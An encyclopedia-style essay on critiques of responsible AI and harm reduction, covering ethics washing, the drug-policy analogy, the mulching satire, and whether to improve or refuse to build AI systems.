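# Critiques of Responsible AI and Harm Reduction in AI Ethics

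## What responsible AI, harm reduction and safe deployment mean

Responsible AI is the usual name for the principles, staff, tools and procedures meant to make AI products fair, safe, transparent and accountable. Most of this work assumes that the products will exist and tries to limit the damage they do. In this it resembles harm reduction, an approach from drug policy that reduces the damage done by an activity without requiring people to stop. Critics argue that such work can make harmful products acceptable, delay regulation and push aside the option of not building them. The terms in this dispute come from several fields, and people often use them loosely.

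### The responsible AI label

The phrase "responsible AI" dates from about 2017, but worry about the social effects of computing is much older. The main American association of computer scientists issued its first guidelines on professional conduct in 1966. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history written for a British public research programme, Tollon and Vallor (2025) trace the phrase to AI companies and large consulting firms that wanted their products to meet public expectations of fairness, privacy and safety. Those expectations became pressing between 2016 and 2019, as journalists and researchers documented problems with AI in recruiting, criminal sentencing and voter profiling, and showed that facial recognition software performed worse on women and on people with darker skin.

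Companies responded by publishing principles. The Partnership on AI, a coalition that included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and IBM, began in 2016 to agree on best practices. Google published its AI Principles in 2018, and OpenAI published its Charter that year. Microsoft adopted six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Facebook, now Meta, set up a responsible AI team in 2019, when more than 80 sets of guidelines already existed.

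Several companies preferred the label "responsible AI" even though an academic field of "AI ethics" already existed. Tollon and Vallor suggest that ethics is open-ended and raises questions about justice and the good life that a company may not want to ask, while responsibility sounds like something an engineer can fulfill by following the right process, with checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks. They present this as a possible reason rather than a documented motive, but it describes fairly well what the label came to cover.

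Organisations increasingly back the principles with policies, specialised staff and technical standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, defines responsible AI as the practices and governance mechanisms meant to ensure that AI systems are safe, fair and beneficial and perform as intended. Its survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey and without respondents from China, found that the share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Specialised staff had the main responsibility for governing AI in 17% of organisations, up from 14%. Among respondents, 36% named an international standard for managing AI systems as an influence on their practice, and 33% named the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

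Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one large programme. The company has a chief responsible AI officer, an internal Responsible AI Standard written in 2019 and recently rebuilt, training for nearly all employees, and a team that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, along with more than 450 "sensitive uses". The programme goes beyond stating principles, but the review counts don't show how much harm it prevents, because they don't include how many reviews changed or stopped a release.

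Part of the field is now law. The European Union's AI Act forbids a few uses of AI and regulates most other risky ones, placing duties on "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of those duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

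In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, issued voluntary guidance that sets out six steps for companies, from writing responsible conduct into their policies to helping repair damage. The third step is to "cease, prevent, and mitigate" adverse impacts, so it covers stopping harm as well as reducing it. The OECD also says that existing frameworks for AI risk deal less fully with involving affected people and repairing harm already done.

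### Harm reduction in drug policy

Needle exchange is the standard example of harm reduction. HIV and hepatitis spread through shared syringes, so an exchange gives drug users sterile ones without asking them to stop injecting. *Seroprevalence of HIV, hepatitis b, and hepatitis c among opioid drug users* dates Amsterdam's programme to 1984. The city started it because a large pharmacy in the centre had stopped selling needles to drug users and because it wanted to slow the spread of hepatitis B. *Harm reduction in the USA* recounts that when HIV tests became available the following year, over 30% of the people who injected drugs tested positive, and the health department rapidly expanded the exchange. Britain then piloted exchanges in several cities, and its evaluators learned that a programme had to be "user friendly" to work.

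Harm reduction accepts that drug use will continue for now and tries to change the conditions that make it so dangerous. In the philosophy thesis *Harm Reduction is a Social Movement*, Solanki (2019) argues that much of the harm comes less from the drugs than from the circumstances in which people take them, and from the prohibition that keeps those circumstances in place. Criminal penalties and stigma lead users to hide their drug use, share needles and avoid doctors. A clinic that treats only people who have given up drugs, or promise to, therefore turns away those at greatest risk. If it drops this condition, it can reach them and has a chance to build trust. Solanki reports evidence that services without this condition reduce HIV infection and overdose more than the alternatives do, and are better at helping people quit.

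A programme can keep abstinence as a goal without making it a condition of help. The Dutch policy described in *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk* ultimately aimed to end drug use, and sought to limit the damage until that became possible. Its less demanding methadone programmes tolerated continued drug use, while a stricter one served people ready to detoxify, and clients could move between them. Amsterdam drug users who took full part in the programmes had a lower risk of HIV and hepatitis C. This association may not be entirely due to the programmes, since people who make full use of them may also be more careful in other ways.

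Accounts of the origins of harm reduction differ in a way that bears on AI. *Open drug scenes*, a comparison of five European cities, traces harm reduction as systematic policy to Amsterdam's municipal health service, which the city council had asked to find ways of reaching "unmotivated" users. The service dispensed methadone from buses and even in police stations. Solanki gives far more credit to activists and drug users, some of whom broke the law to help one another, and to a network around Liverpool that launched the field's journal in 1989 and its first international conference in 1990. The two accounts can both be true, since a city can turn what users and activists began into policy. But the activists feared losing their movement to professionals. Solanki quotes Paul Cherashore, an American activist who complained in 2001 that policies designed by professionals who do not use drugs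 would serve the needs of professionals.

Drug users helped to create harm reduction for themselves. They take the risk, suffer most of the damage, and decide whether to accept a clean needle. With AI, these roles often fall to different people. The company that sells the product also chooses the safeguards, and the product may harm people who never bought or used it, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening tool. Stanford HAI describes another case, in which fraudsters used AI-generated video to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong and some of his fans sent them money. Responsible AI teams are also funded by the company whose product they examine, while needle exchanges are not funded by heroin sales.

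This weakens the analogy. Harm reduction drops the demand for abstinence because that demand drives away the people who need help. A demand that a company not release a product may fail for other reasons, but it does not cut off the people harmed by the product from care. The analogy works better when users themselves are at risk, such as people who become dependent on a companion chatbot, but even then the seller usually designs the protection.

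### Safe deployment

Safe deployment means releasing an AI system with tests and safeguards that its developer judges sufficient. At Microsoft, for example, where the procedure follows the NIST framework, staff first map a product's risks, then measure them with standard evaluations and simulated attacks. They add mitigations such as filters, access controls and age limits until the risk falls to what the company considers "an acceptable level". A central review checks this work before release, and monitoring and incident response continue afterwards. For its most capable models, Microsoft also has a frontier safety framework, a published policy for finding and limiting severe risks.

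Because the definition relies on someone's judgement, a system can be safe by the developer's standard and unsafe by that of a neighbour, a regulator or a rival. The judgement also depends on how the system is tested. Stanford HAI reports that, in ordinary use, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, but every model tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around its safeguards.

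### AI ethics and AI safety

Most of the ideas behind responsible AI, harm reduction and safe deployment come from two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics focuses on present social harms and on power, including discrimination, surveillance, the treatment of workers, the environmental harm caused by computing, and who gets to make decisions about AI. It draws on studies of algorithmic bias, critical theory and the sociology of science. AI safety focuses on severe accidents, deliberate misuse and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It grew partly out of mid-twentieth-century work on control, and many of its researchers joined because they were concerned about human extinction.

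The two fields clashed publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, who also wanted to limit the damage AI does, objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

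Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace much of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers to a factual disagreement about how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. Safety researchers tend to think this will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers have tended to consider the likelihood negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Safety researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

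The picture of two camps is partly a caricature, as Bristow and colleagues insist. Many people hold views from both sides or from neither. Both fields want binding rules and impact assessments before release, both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both believe that technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously. Some of the division comes from vocabulary. If "safety" refers only to extinction, then a biased policing tool is not a safety problem, even when it gets people arrested. Companies have meanwhile brought the two agendas together. Microsoft, for example, now handles loss of control and emotional dependence on chatbots under the same standard. A critique of responsible AI therefore also applies to safety work that helps a company release a product.

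### Three claims in one critique

In the critics' general account, a company builds a product that harms people, or may do so, and then publishes principles, hires ethicists, tests the product and repairs the faults that engineers can measure. These efforts, they argue, reassure customers and lawmakers that experts are handling the problem, so the product spreads, regulation comes late or in a weaker form, and people stop discussing whether anyone should have built the product. Some critics add that the company intended this from the start. They accuse it of ethics washing, the use of ethical language to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without a matching change in conduct.

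This argument contains three separate claims: that the work does not reduce harm, that it helps the product spread, and that it is insincere. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a sincere team writes a fairness checklist that no engineer ever opens. The checklist does not reduce harm, but it does not increase sales either. If the team instead makes a hiring tool less biased, and more employers buy it for that reason, the work is sincere and reduces harm per applicant, but it also helps the product spread. A company that adds a safeguard only to please a journalist is insincere, but the safeguard may still reduce harm, and customers may never notice it.

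A product that is safer per use can still do more harm in total if it is used more widely. Let *h* be the average harm per use and *n* the number of uses, so that total harm is *h* × *n*. If safeguards cut harm per use by a fraction *r*, and the reputation they bring raises use by a fraction *a*, total harm becomes (1 − *r*)(1 + *a*) × *h* × *n*. This is an increase whenever *a* is greater than *r*/(1 − *r*). If safeguards remove a fifth of the harm per use, total harm rises when they increase use by more than a quarter. If they remove half, it rises only when use more than doubles. This crude model ignores the product's benefits. It counts only the adoption effect, which is the extra use that comes from the product being seen as responsible or safe, and excludes growth that would have happened anyway.

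Companies expect responsible AI work to increase adoption. Microsoft calls trust "a key adoption enabler", and in a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 29% of respondents said responsible AI policies had increased user adoption, while 25% said they had reduced the number of incidents. These are managers' impressions of their own policies, and they don't include effect sizes that could go into the formula. But they suggest that such policies can reduce harm per use while increasing use. This is a problem both for critics who think the work achieves nothing and for defenders who count only the incidents it prevents.

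Each claim also needs a different kind of evidence. To learn whether the work reduces harm, researchers have to measure harm with and without it. Testing the adoption effect requires comparing how much people use or accept a product when they believe it is responsible and when they do not. The best evidence of insincerity is what people inside a company wrote or said at the time and what the company did once its principles began to cost money. A company's motives, good or bad, do not show whether its safeguards worked.

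## The argument that ethics language legitimises harmful products

Legitimation means making a product, company or practice appear acceptable, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. No single critic sets out in full the argument that responsible AI legitimises harmful products. Pieced together from several of them, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI products do serious harm that better design cannot remove, because the harm comes from what the product is for or from who controls it.
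2. Responsible AI work mostly asks how to build and run a product well, and rarely whether anyone should build it.
3. This work makes customers, lawmakers and the public more willing to accept the product.
4. People who accept a product press less hard for laws against it, or for the option of not building it.
5. So responsible AI work on these products helps serious harm to continue.

Critics argue that ethics language legitimises harmful products by standing in for regulation, replacing the question of what a product is for with narrow criteria, shifting responsibility to users or individual systems, and presupposing that the product will be built.

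### How strong the premises are

It is a moral judgement that some products do harm that design cannot remove, and almost everyone accepts it for some imaginable product. People disagree about which real products do such harm. Those who think the problem with police facial recognition is that it misidentifies Black people will expect better training data to help, while those who object to the surveillance itself will expect better data to make things worse. The argument applies only to products whose harm design cannot remove, though critics sometimes write as if it covered the whole industry.

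Companies believe that responsibility increases acceptance. Raso (2024) notes in *Responsible AI* that the Vector Institute, a research hub in Toronto, makes the same assumption in its trust and safety principles. Their shared hope is weak evidence that responsibility has this effect.

The argument is weakest where it claims that public acceptance of a product reduces pressure for laws. Drivers, for example, accept cars but still support speed limits. Published principles also give journalists and a company's own staff a standard they can later use to criticise it, so they could either strengthen or weaken public pressure.

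Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the lost pressure had some chance of working and the work removes too little harm to make up for the loss. Let *p* be the chance that a law or a campaign stops the product if nobody does the responsible AI work, *q* the smaller chance if somebody does it, and *r* the fraction of the harm that the work removes when the product goes ahead. Leaving aside any change in how many people use the product, the work increases expected harm when *r* is less than (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If the work lowers the chance of stopping the product from 30% to 10%, it has to remove more than about 22% of the harm to reduce expected harm. If it lowers the chance from 2% to 1%, it has to remove only slightly more than 1%.

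Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a ban was ever likely. Critics tend to have in mind cases like police facial recognition, which San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville in Massachusetts have banned, while defenders tend to be thinking of products that they expect to arrive whatever anyone does.

The argument's premises don't mention motive, but some critics add bad motives. Biopolitical Philosophy's blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) calls it naive to think that technology billionaires have any real interest in ethics, and says the ethicists they hire are there to rubber-stamp the latest project. This makes the argument more vivid but easier to refute, since one sincere ethics team with some influence is a counterexample. The argument is harder to refute without bad motives, because sincere teams can also fail. The technologist Berjon uses "ethicswishing" to describe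 the mistaken belief that understanding technology and being committed to ethics make people well equipped. A team with this belief could legitimise a bad product without deceiving anyone else, though it might deceive itself.

### Ethics in place of regulation

In the late 2010s, most policymakers agreed that something had to be done about digital technology, but few knew what to do. Wagner (2018) argues in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that ethics appealed to them as the easy option. Governments that were unwilling or unable to regulate could endorse ethical guidelines instead, and companies could relabel their existing self-regulation as ethics.

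One of Wagner's examples comes from a conference panel. A member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. The company's ethics, as she presented them, had little to do with whether it had obeyed the law. Wagner worries that an ethical framework meant to go beyond the law can also give people a way to ignore it.

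Wagner's main example is the European Commission, which announced that it would base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already binding, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not just call for companies to respect the rights in it. Once those rights reappear in voluntary guidelines, they become what he calls "potential" rights. Nobody can go to court over a breach of the guidelines, and the Commission had only hinted that it might legislate if companies behaved badly enough. Someone who wants the rights to become enforceable therefore has reason to hope that companies violate them often and in public.

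An insider's account of how the guidelines were written supports part of this. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) recounts the experience of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who was one of four ethicists on the Commission's 52-member expert group. He was asked to draft "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should pursue. Industry representatives wanted a more positive vision and had the red lines removed. Metzinger called the final text "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague".

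But the EU later passed the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, so in Wagner's main example the guidelines did not permanently replace law. They may have delayed it, or they may have helped by getting officials used to the subject. The history fits either explanation, and nobody can know what would have happened if the EU had skipped the guidelines and started legislating in 2018.

Wagner would keep ethical frameworks, but he distinguishes "thin" ones from "thick" ones. He says a thick framework should involve affected groups early and regularly, allow independent external oversight, and openly explain the reasons for each decision. It should also have a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them, so that a company can't go "ethics shopping" for whichever principles suit it. It must not substitute ethics for fundamental or human rights, and it must state what happens when its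 commitments conflict with the law. The list is a useful test, but a framework could meet every item on it and still leave nobody with the power to stop a product.

### Narrow criteria and the mulching satire

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a fictional audit in the style of a conference paper. The three University of Washington researchers pose as consultants to Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented multinational that turns elderly people into food. The company began with volunteers, whose families it paid, but ran short of them. It now uses an algorithm to search social media and communications data for people with few social ties. A computer vision system picks out those who look older than 60, and drones collect them. Members of the public dislike the idea, so the company asks for help in making the system ethical.

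The consultants apply a standard framework, under which an algorithm should be fair, accountable and transparent. They start with fairness, which they take to mean that errors fall evenly across racial and gender groups. They test the algorithm on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, and find that it marks 44.6% of white cisgender men for mulching but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The company's engineers then collect data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the neglected groups. This brings the rates for all thirty groups to between 41.2% and 56.9%, and the consultants declare the result far fairer.

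Keyes and colleagues leave a joke in their numbers unexplained. The engineers achieved fairness entirely by raising the rates for everyone except white men, whose rate did not change. If the thirty groups are weighted equally, the average share of people marked for death rose from 9% to about 50%. An audit that measures only differences between groups records this as an improvement.

For accountability, the drone now gives each selected person ten seconds to object. Those who object speak to a human operator, the "death doula", who can reverse the decision. After a mulching, the company tells the relatives which food products contain the deceased and gives them 30 days to appeal. If they win, the company can't bring the person back, but it offers another elderly person of equal or greater "wholesomeness" at a discount.

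For transparency, the drone recites the variables behind the decision, such as numbers of Facebook friends and birthday cards, and the person's score on each. People who narrowly escape selection receive the same information by letter, and executives like these letters because they are free advertising. The company also promises not to sue outside researchers who examine its software, and opens a website where anyone can upload a photograph and see the result, which gives the company more data.

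In their discussion, the consultants mention and dismiss the objection that they have treated a moral question as one of implementation. The critics they imagine say the real problem is that "they're making people into sausage", and also accuse the consultants of giving the company a stamp of scientific approval.

The satire proves that a system can pass such tests and still be unacceptable. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, even an invented one. A defender of the framework can reply that ten seconds with a drone isn't accountability in any serious sense, and that no system can be fair to people it kills against their will. That seems right, but "fair" then includes a judgement about what the system is for. The critics were asking for that judgement, and an audit of error rates leaves it out.

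The satire does not prove that the tests are useless. A hiring tool with a legitimate purpose can still reject women for no good reason, and an audit may be the only way to find out. The satire also can't show how many real products resemble the mulching system, or whether real audits reassure anybody.

Less gruesome cases have the same structure. In 2018 Microsoft presented its facial recognition's improved accuracy across skin tones as a matter of inclusion. The technologist Nabil Hassein had already asked who would benefit from systems that reliably identify Black people, given how police have used surveillance against them. Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* describes a more ordinary mismatch, in which a social media company values transparency and reviews its moderation decisions rigorously but still reaches bad outcomes because it applies those decisions unevenly and without regard to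 context.

### Responsibility moved to users and single systems

A benefits office that wrongly cuts off a claimant has usually relied on a combination of software, old databases, front-line staff and the agency's own rules. Raso argues that responsible AI initiatives obscure this combination. Her main example is the Montréal Declaration, a statement of ten principles published in December 2018 after two years of consultations. It contrasts artificial with natural intelligence, as though a decision came either from a machine or from a person. Someone who follows it will ask whether the algorithm's output can be justified, which is reasonable but addresses only one part of the process. The wrong may lie in how the parts fit together, for which no single developer is accountable.

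The Declaration also places harm in the future. It refers to the responsible "development" of AI and to risks to come, although governments were already using algorithms that denied people benefits or undermined their credibility. Raso argues that always describing harm as yet to happen makes it possible to postpone responsibility for it.

She calls responsible AI "self-legitimizing" because its promoters help to decide what responsibility requires before they claim to practise it. The consultations behind the Declaration included philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, but the team that ran them had nobody from disability studies, race studies, or science and technology studies, fields with a long record of criticising such systems. Some of her inferences go too far. The Declaration condemns domination based on differences in power, wealth or knowledge, and she concludes that hierarchies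 of race or gender would seem acceptable under it. Leaving race and gender off the list is poor drafting, but it doesn't imply that those hierarchies are acceptable. Her argument about the benefits office doesn't depend on this reading. She concludes that responsible AI matters and needs a redesign, with separate duties for each actor and room for open dissent.

Inside companies, responsibility tends to fall on engineers. Green observes that codes of ethics for computing address the conduct of individual professionals but not their employers' motives, and that these engineers can seldom change corporate strategy. Executives may not even tell them what a project is for. In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, the philosopher Tafani describes the general pattern as turning collective problems into individual duties and political problems into technical ones.

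The burden can also fall on users. When critics complained that social media companies design their products to capture attention, Google added "digital wellness" tools to its Android phones. These tools help people who want to use their phones less, but they do not change the business of selling attention.

Harcourt, a philosopher and interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thinks critics can make the opposite mistake. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), he coined "us-washing" for criticism that makes the public look innocent. He recalls a note taped to a railway station cash register, telling staff to smile when they gave change. People who turned smiles into a customer service tool, he argues, shouldn't be surprised that they have now built chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved. He includes consumers, who he says learned to treat others as means to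 their own satisfaction well before chatbots existed.

This is a fair warning against treating demand for AI products as something companies simply impose. It applies best to products people choose to use, such as chatbots and dating sites, and poorly to a claimant whose benefits an algorithm has stopped. "We" also includes people with very different amounts of power. If the fault lies with human nature, or with every consumer, then the executive who approved the product is no more to blame than the cashier, and Tafani's complaint applies to Harcourt too. He does not excuse companies, though, and calls disdain for ethics washing justified.

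### Statements that assume the product will be built

The best textual evidence that ethics language leaves out the option of not building a system comes from *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's 2019 study of seven public statements on ethical AI. The earliest was OpenAI's, from December 2015, and the latest was the Toronto Declaration of May 2018, drafted largely by human rights groups. The others came from the Partnership on AI, the Montréal group, the Center for Humane Technology, a research community on fairness in machine learning, and Axon, the police equipment company formerly called Taser. One researcher annotated the texts and developed a set of themes, which the other two reviewed, looking for places where the statements diverged.

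Greene and colleagues found that the statements treated AI as an inevitable force to which society must adapt. The Partnership on AI, for example, wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. This framing limited ethical debate to how to design and introduce the systems, and left what the researchers call "better building" as the only way forward. Axon's chief executive said that it would be naive and counterproductive to deny police the new technology. He also made clear that the company's new ethics board could not veto its plans.

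Business decisions did not receive the same scrutiny as design. The Montréal Declaration mentioned the concentration of wealth in a few AI companies, but the principle that followed was about developing AI that reduces discrimination. The Center for Humane Technology criticised the business of capturing attention but mostly proposed design changes, several of which Facebook and Google had already adopted.

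Greene and colleagues' claim that no statement offered "not building" as an alternative is slightly too strong given their own evidence. The Toronto Declaration said that companies "should consider not deploying" a system whose risk of discrimination or other rights violations was too high or impossible to mitigate. The Partnership on AI opposed technologies that would violate human rights or international conventions. Both statements are weak, and the first concerns deployment, after the system has been built, but they show that ethics language can be used to set limits.

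The study's seven prominent statements, published over two and a half years, are also a small sample of a field that has since changed, as the OECD's advice to "cease" harmful impacts shows. The study establishes that influential people, several of them paid by AI companies, wrote about the ethics of AI for years and said very little about when to stop. It can't show what readers concluded. Few people read a guide to safe bridge-building as an argument that a town needs a bridge, even though the guide assumes one will be built.

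### Whether to give up on ethics

If ethics language legitimises harmful products, one response is to stop using it. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, comes close to doing so. He calls AI principles meaningless, because words like "fairness" and "well-being" can fit almost any product. The Montréal principles, for instance, promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, while computing adds to carbon emissions that harm many of them. He also calls the principles isolated, because they come from an industry and an education system that otherwise ignore ethics, and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences.

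Munn then makes the stronger claim that principles are dangerous as well as useless. He argues that, in what he calls a zero-sum world, the money and expertise that go into them are unavailable for better work. He gives no figures for this, and the claim holds only if a company that stopped writing principles would spend the savings on something more useful to the public, rather than on advertising, for example. The point is more convincing for universities and public bodies, which have limited budgets for studying AI and some freedom in how to use them.

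Despite his paper's title, Munn recommends that companies be required to consult the groups that AI harms, publish documentation of their data and models, and audit their systems, with these duties enforced by lawsuits, fines and bans. Much of this is now called responsible AI. Munn is criticising lists of principles, so readers who cite him against the whole field overextend his argument. One of his examples of useful narrow work is a facial analysis dataset balanced by gender and skin type, which is more or less what the mulching engineers built. The satire does not apply to Munn's position, because he also wants broader questions asked about power and a way to halt a service altogether.

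Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against treating ethics itself as the problem. She attributes ethics bashing to three mistakes: seeing moral philosophy as only a cover for bad conduct, assuming people must choose between it and political organising, and dismissing it as ivory-tower talk. The objection to the mulching system, which makes people into food, is a moral one, so a critic who rejects moral reasoning along with corporate ethics boards can no longer explain what is wrong with the system.

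In a longer version published in 2021, Bietti uses surveillance to show how moral reasoning affects policy. If surveillance is wrong because it stops people from developing freely, some personalised services might be acceptable as long as they empower people and everyone can benefit. If it is wrong because it leads to discrimination, the remedy is to reduce the discrimination. If it is wrong because it denies people equal respect, the remedy may be to ban it. Responsible AI programmes readily accommodate the argument about discrimination, while the other two arguments come from philosophy. Bietti concludes on moral grounds that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong".

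Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, agrees that ethics is worth keeping but thinks this defence excuses philosophers too easily. If companies can misuse AI ethics so easily, something about the way people practise it may be to blame. He suspects the habit of writing general principles, which anyone can endorse without saying what they would do in a particular case. He cites the experience of the philosophers Jonsen and Toulmin, who served on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members came from very different backgrounds and usually agreed about specific cases, but began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their judgements.

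Van Maanen proposes four questions instead of principles, three of them adapted from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss. Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act? What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate, and how does the proposed action relate to that? Who should one work with on the answers? The first question is enough to reject the mulching system, because a company is killing lonely old people for its own profit, a problem the fairness audit does not address.

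However, the questions are no more binding than the principles. A company could hire someone to answer them, file the answers and carry on as before. Van Maanen's approach makes it harder to avoid the subject of power, but someone outside the company still has to be able to act on what they learn.

### Seat belts and drug trials

If legitimising a product were enough to condemn safety work, it would also condemn seat belts and drug trials, which few critics of responsible AI would want. Seat belts make a dangerous product feel safer, and the engineers who design them don't ask whether there should be fewer cars. A drug trial, often paid for by the manufacturer, makes a medicine acceptable to doctors and so increases its sales.

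The most obvious difference is that death is the purpose of the mulching system, whereas crashes are a side effect of cars, so seat belts can remove part of the harm without changing what cars are for. The argument's first premise, that design can't remove this kind of harm, therefore fails for crashes. It fails less clearly for cars as a whole, because seat belts do nothing for pedestrians or the climate and could harm both if they led people to drive more. Someone who thinks cities should do without cars could consistently make the whole argument against seat belts, but they would need evidence that seat belts kept cars popular. Critics of responsible AI need the same kind of evidence.

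A regulator can refuse to approve a medicine after a drug trial, and the manufacturer knows this before the trial begins. Axon's ethics board and the advisory council that Google announced in 2019 had no such power. Raso draws a similar contrast with lawyers and engineers. Their codes of conduct are about as vague as the Montréal Declaration, but the vagueness is tolerable because the codes are backed by complaints procedures and penalties, including the loss of a licence.

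Drug trials also test for benefit. They compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't, to see whether it helps as well as what side effects it has. Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, asks for something similar in an interview with the AI Now Institute ahead of India's 2026 AI summit. She says governments adopt AI because of what it promises, and should demand sound evidence of the benefits its sellers claim as well as evidence about risks. An audit of error rates doesn't provide evidence of benefit, so the mulching system could pass its fairness audit even though it would have failed a drug trial for killing patients.

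By these standards, much responsible AI work falls somewhere between the seat belt and the mulching audit. A tool that screens job applicants, for example, serves an ordinary purpose, and making it less biased removes a real harm, much as a seat belt does. But in many places employers can use such a tool without outside approval, and the EU has postponed its requirements for these systems. The legitimation argument has some force here, and the best answer to it is probably to require outside approval and evidence of benefit rather than to stop testing for bias.

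General-purpose models are harder to judge because they have no single purpose to examine. The same model can draft a student's cover letter and a fraudster's email. Deciding whether it should exist means weighing uses that nobody has yet listed. The mulching satire gives little help with this, because the purpose of the system it describes is enough to settle the question. Critics of a general-purpose model have to say which uses they would forbid, or object to the whole model on other grounds, such as who controls it.

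## Reducing harm from within or refusing to take part

Someone who thinks an AI product does harm can try to improve it or refuse to take part. Refusal means declining to build, study, use or improve a system, on the ground that it should not exist or that nobody should use it for that purpose. A student who won't use a chatbot gives up a tool but barely affects the market, while an engineer who won't build one may deprive an employer of a skill it needs. An argument against refusing to use AI may therefore not apply to refusing to build it.

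### The case for improving what exists

In *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, published in Undark, Moore and Ogbunu (2026) argue that billions of people will keep using AI, which is widely available and makes their lives easier. The two professors sympathise with critics who call themselves AI Luddites, and they want the public to own and control the technology. But they think that advice to avoid AI leaves people unable to judge it and hurts the people it is meant to protect, because privileged students already use AI to write college essays and learn languages, and abstinence would deny others the same help. They would rather have experts in the public sector test these systems and help communities decide whether and how to use them.

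The essay's main analogy is abstinence-only sex education, which research has found to be ineffective or even counterproductive at reducing teenage pregnancy and sexually transmitted disease. The analogy fits advice to users quite well. Abstinence-only teaching fails because teachers can't control what their pupils do. But a company that decides against building a product only has to control itself, and a city that bans police facial recognition only has to supervise one police department. So the essay makes a good case against telling people to stay away from chatbots, but it gives a company little reason to build one.

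*Generative AI Abstinence and Harm Reduction* (Harihareswara, 2025) describes a specific need that AI can meet. In July 2025, a New York City commission was considering a major change to the city's primary elections and was accepting public comments until 15 July. It had held a four-and-a-half-hour hearing with 57 speakers, and official transcripts of such hearings can take weeks. Harihareswara, a programmer, searched YouTube's automatic captions to find out what people had said. She later realised that the website citymeetings.nyc, which she had dismissed because it used AI, had probably published a transcript and summaries within a day. After reading that its founder reviewed and corrected the output at several stages, she concluded that the site would have helped her write better testimony.

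Harihareswara had mostly abstained from generative AI until then, and the review steps made her much more likely to use the site. Her case is a small example of the adoption effect, and the extra use probably did some good. She also noticed that the founder had explained how he dealt with invented facts but hadn't discussed bias, energy use or other ethical problems with the underlying models, which human review of the summaries doesn't address.

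A team that wants to reduce harm needs to know what to look for. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms they described into five types:

- Representational harms demean or stereotype a group, for example through the labels that software attaches to photographs.
- Allocative harms deprive people of resources or opportunities, such as a loan or a job.
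- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others.
- Interpersonal harms include stalking and the sharing of intimate images without consent.
- Societal harms affect whole communities or institutions, for example by spreading misinformation or deepening inequality.

About 80% of the sources described more than one type of harm, so a team that checks only for unequal error rates will probably miss some. The eleven researchers, eight of whom worked at Google, wrote the taxonomy for people who build products. They warn that any such list draws attention to some problems and away from others, and that technical fixes alone can't remedy these harms. In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Johnson (2023) compares minimising harms to whac-a-mole, because each harm goes away for a while and then returns.

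### The case for refusal

American courts often use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2016 a team that included Chelsea Barabas, a researcher at MIT, planned a platform for checking the accuracy and bias of these tools, in the hope that judges would release more people. *Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022) recounts that the team invited community organisers to help design the platform, but they declined. They said the problem was the judges, who routinely locked people up before trial although the law makes such detention an exception. The team dropped the platform and used court data to build a different tool, which estimates the risk that a given judge will unlawfully detain someone.

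The researchers kept their statistical methods but rejected the original purpose. They gave up little by doing so, since the research Barabas cites had found that the original risk tools made no significant difference to judges' release decisions. Changing projects doesn't show that fewer people went to jail, but it does answer the complaint that refusal means doing nothing.

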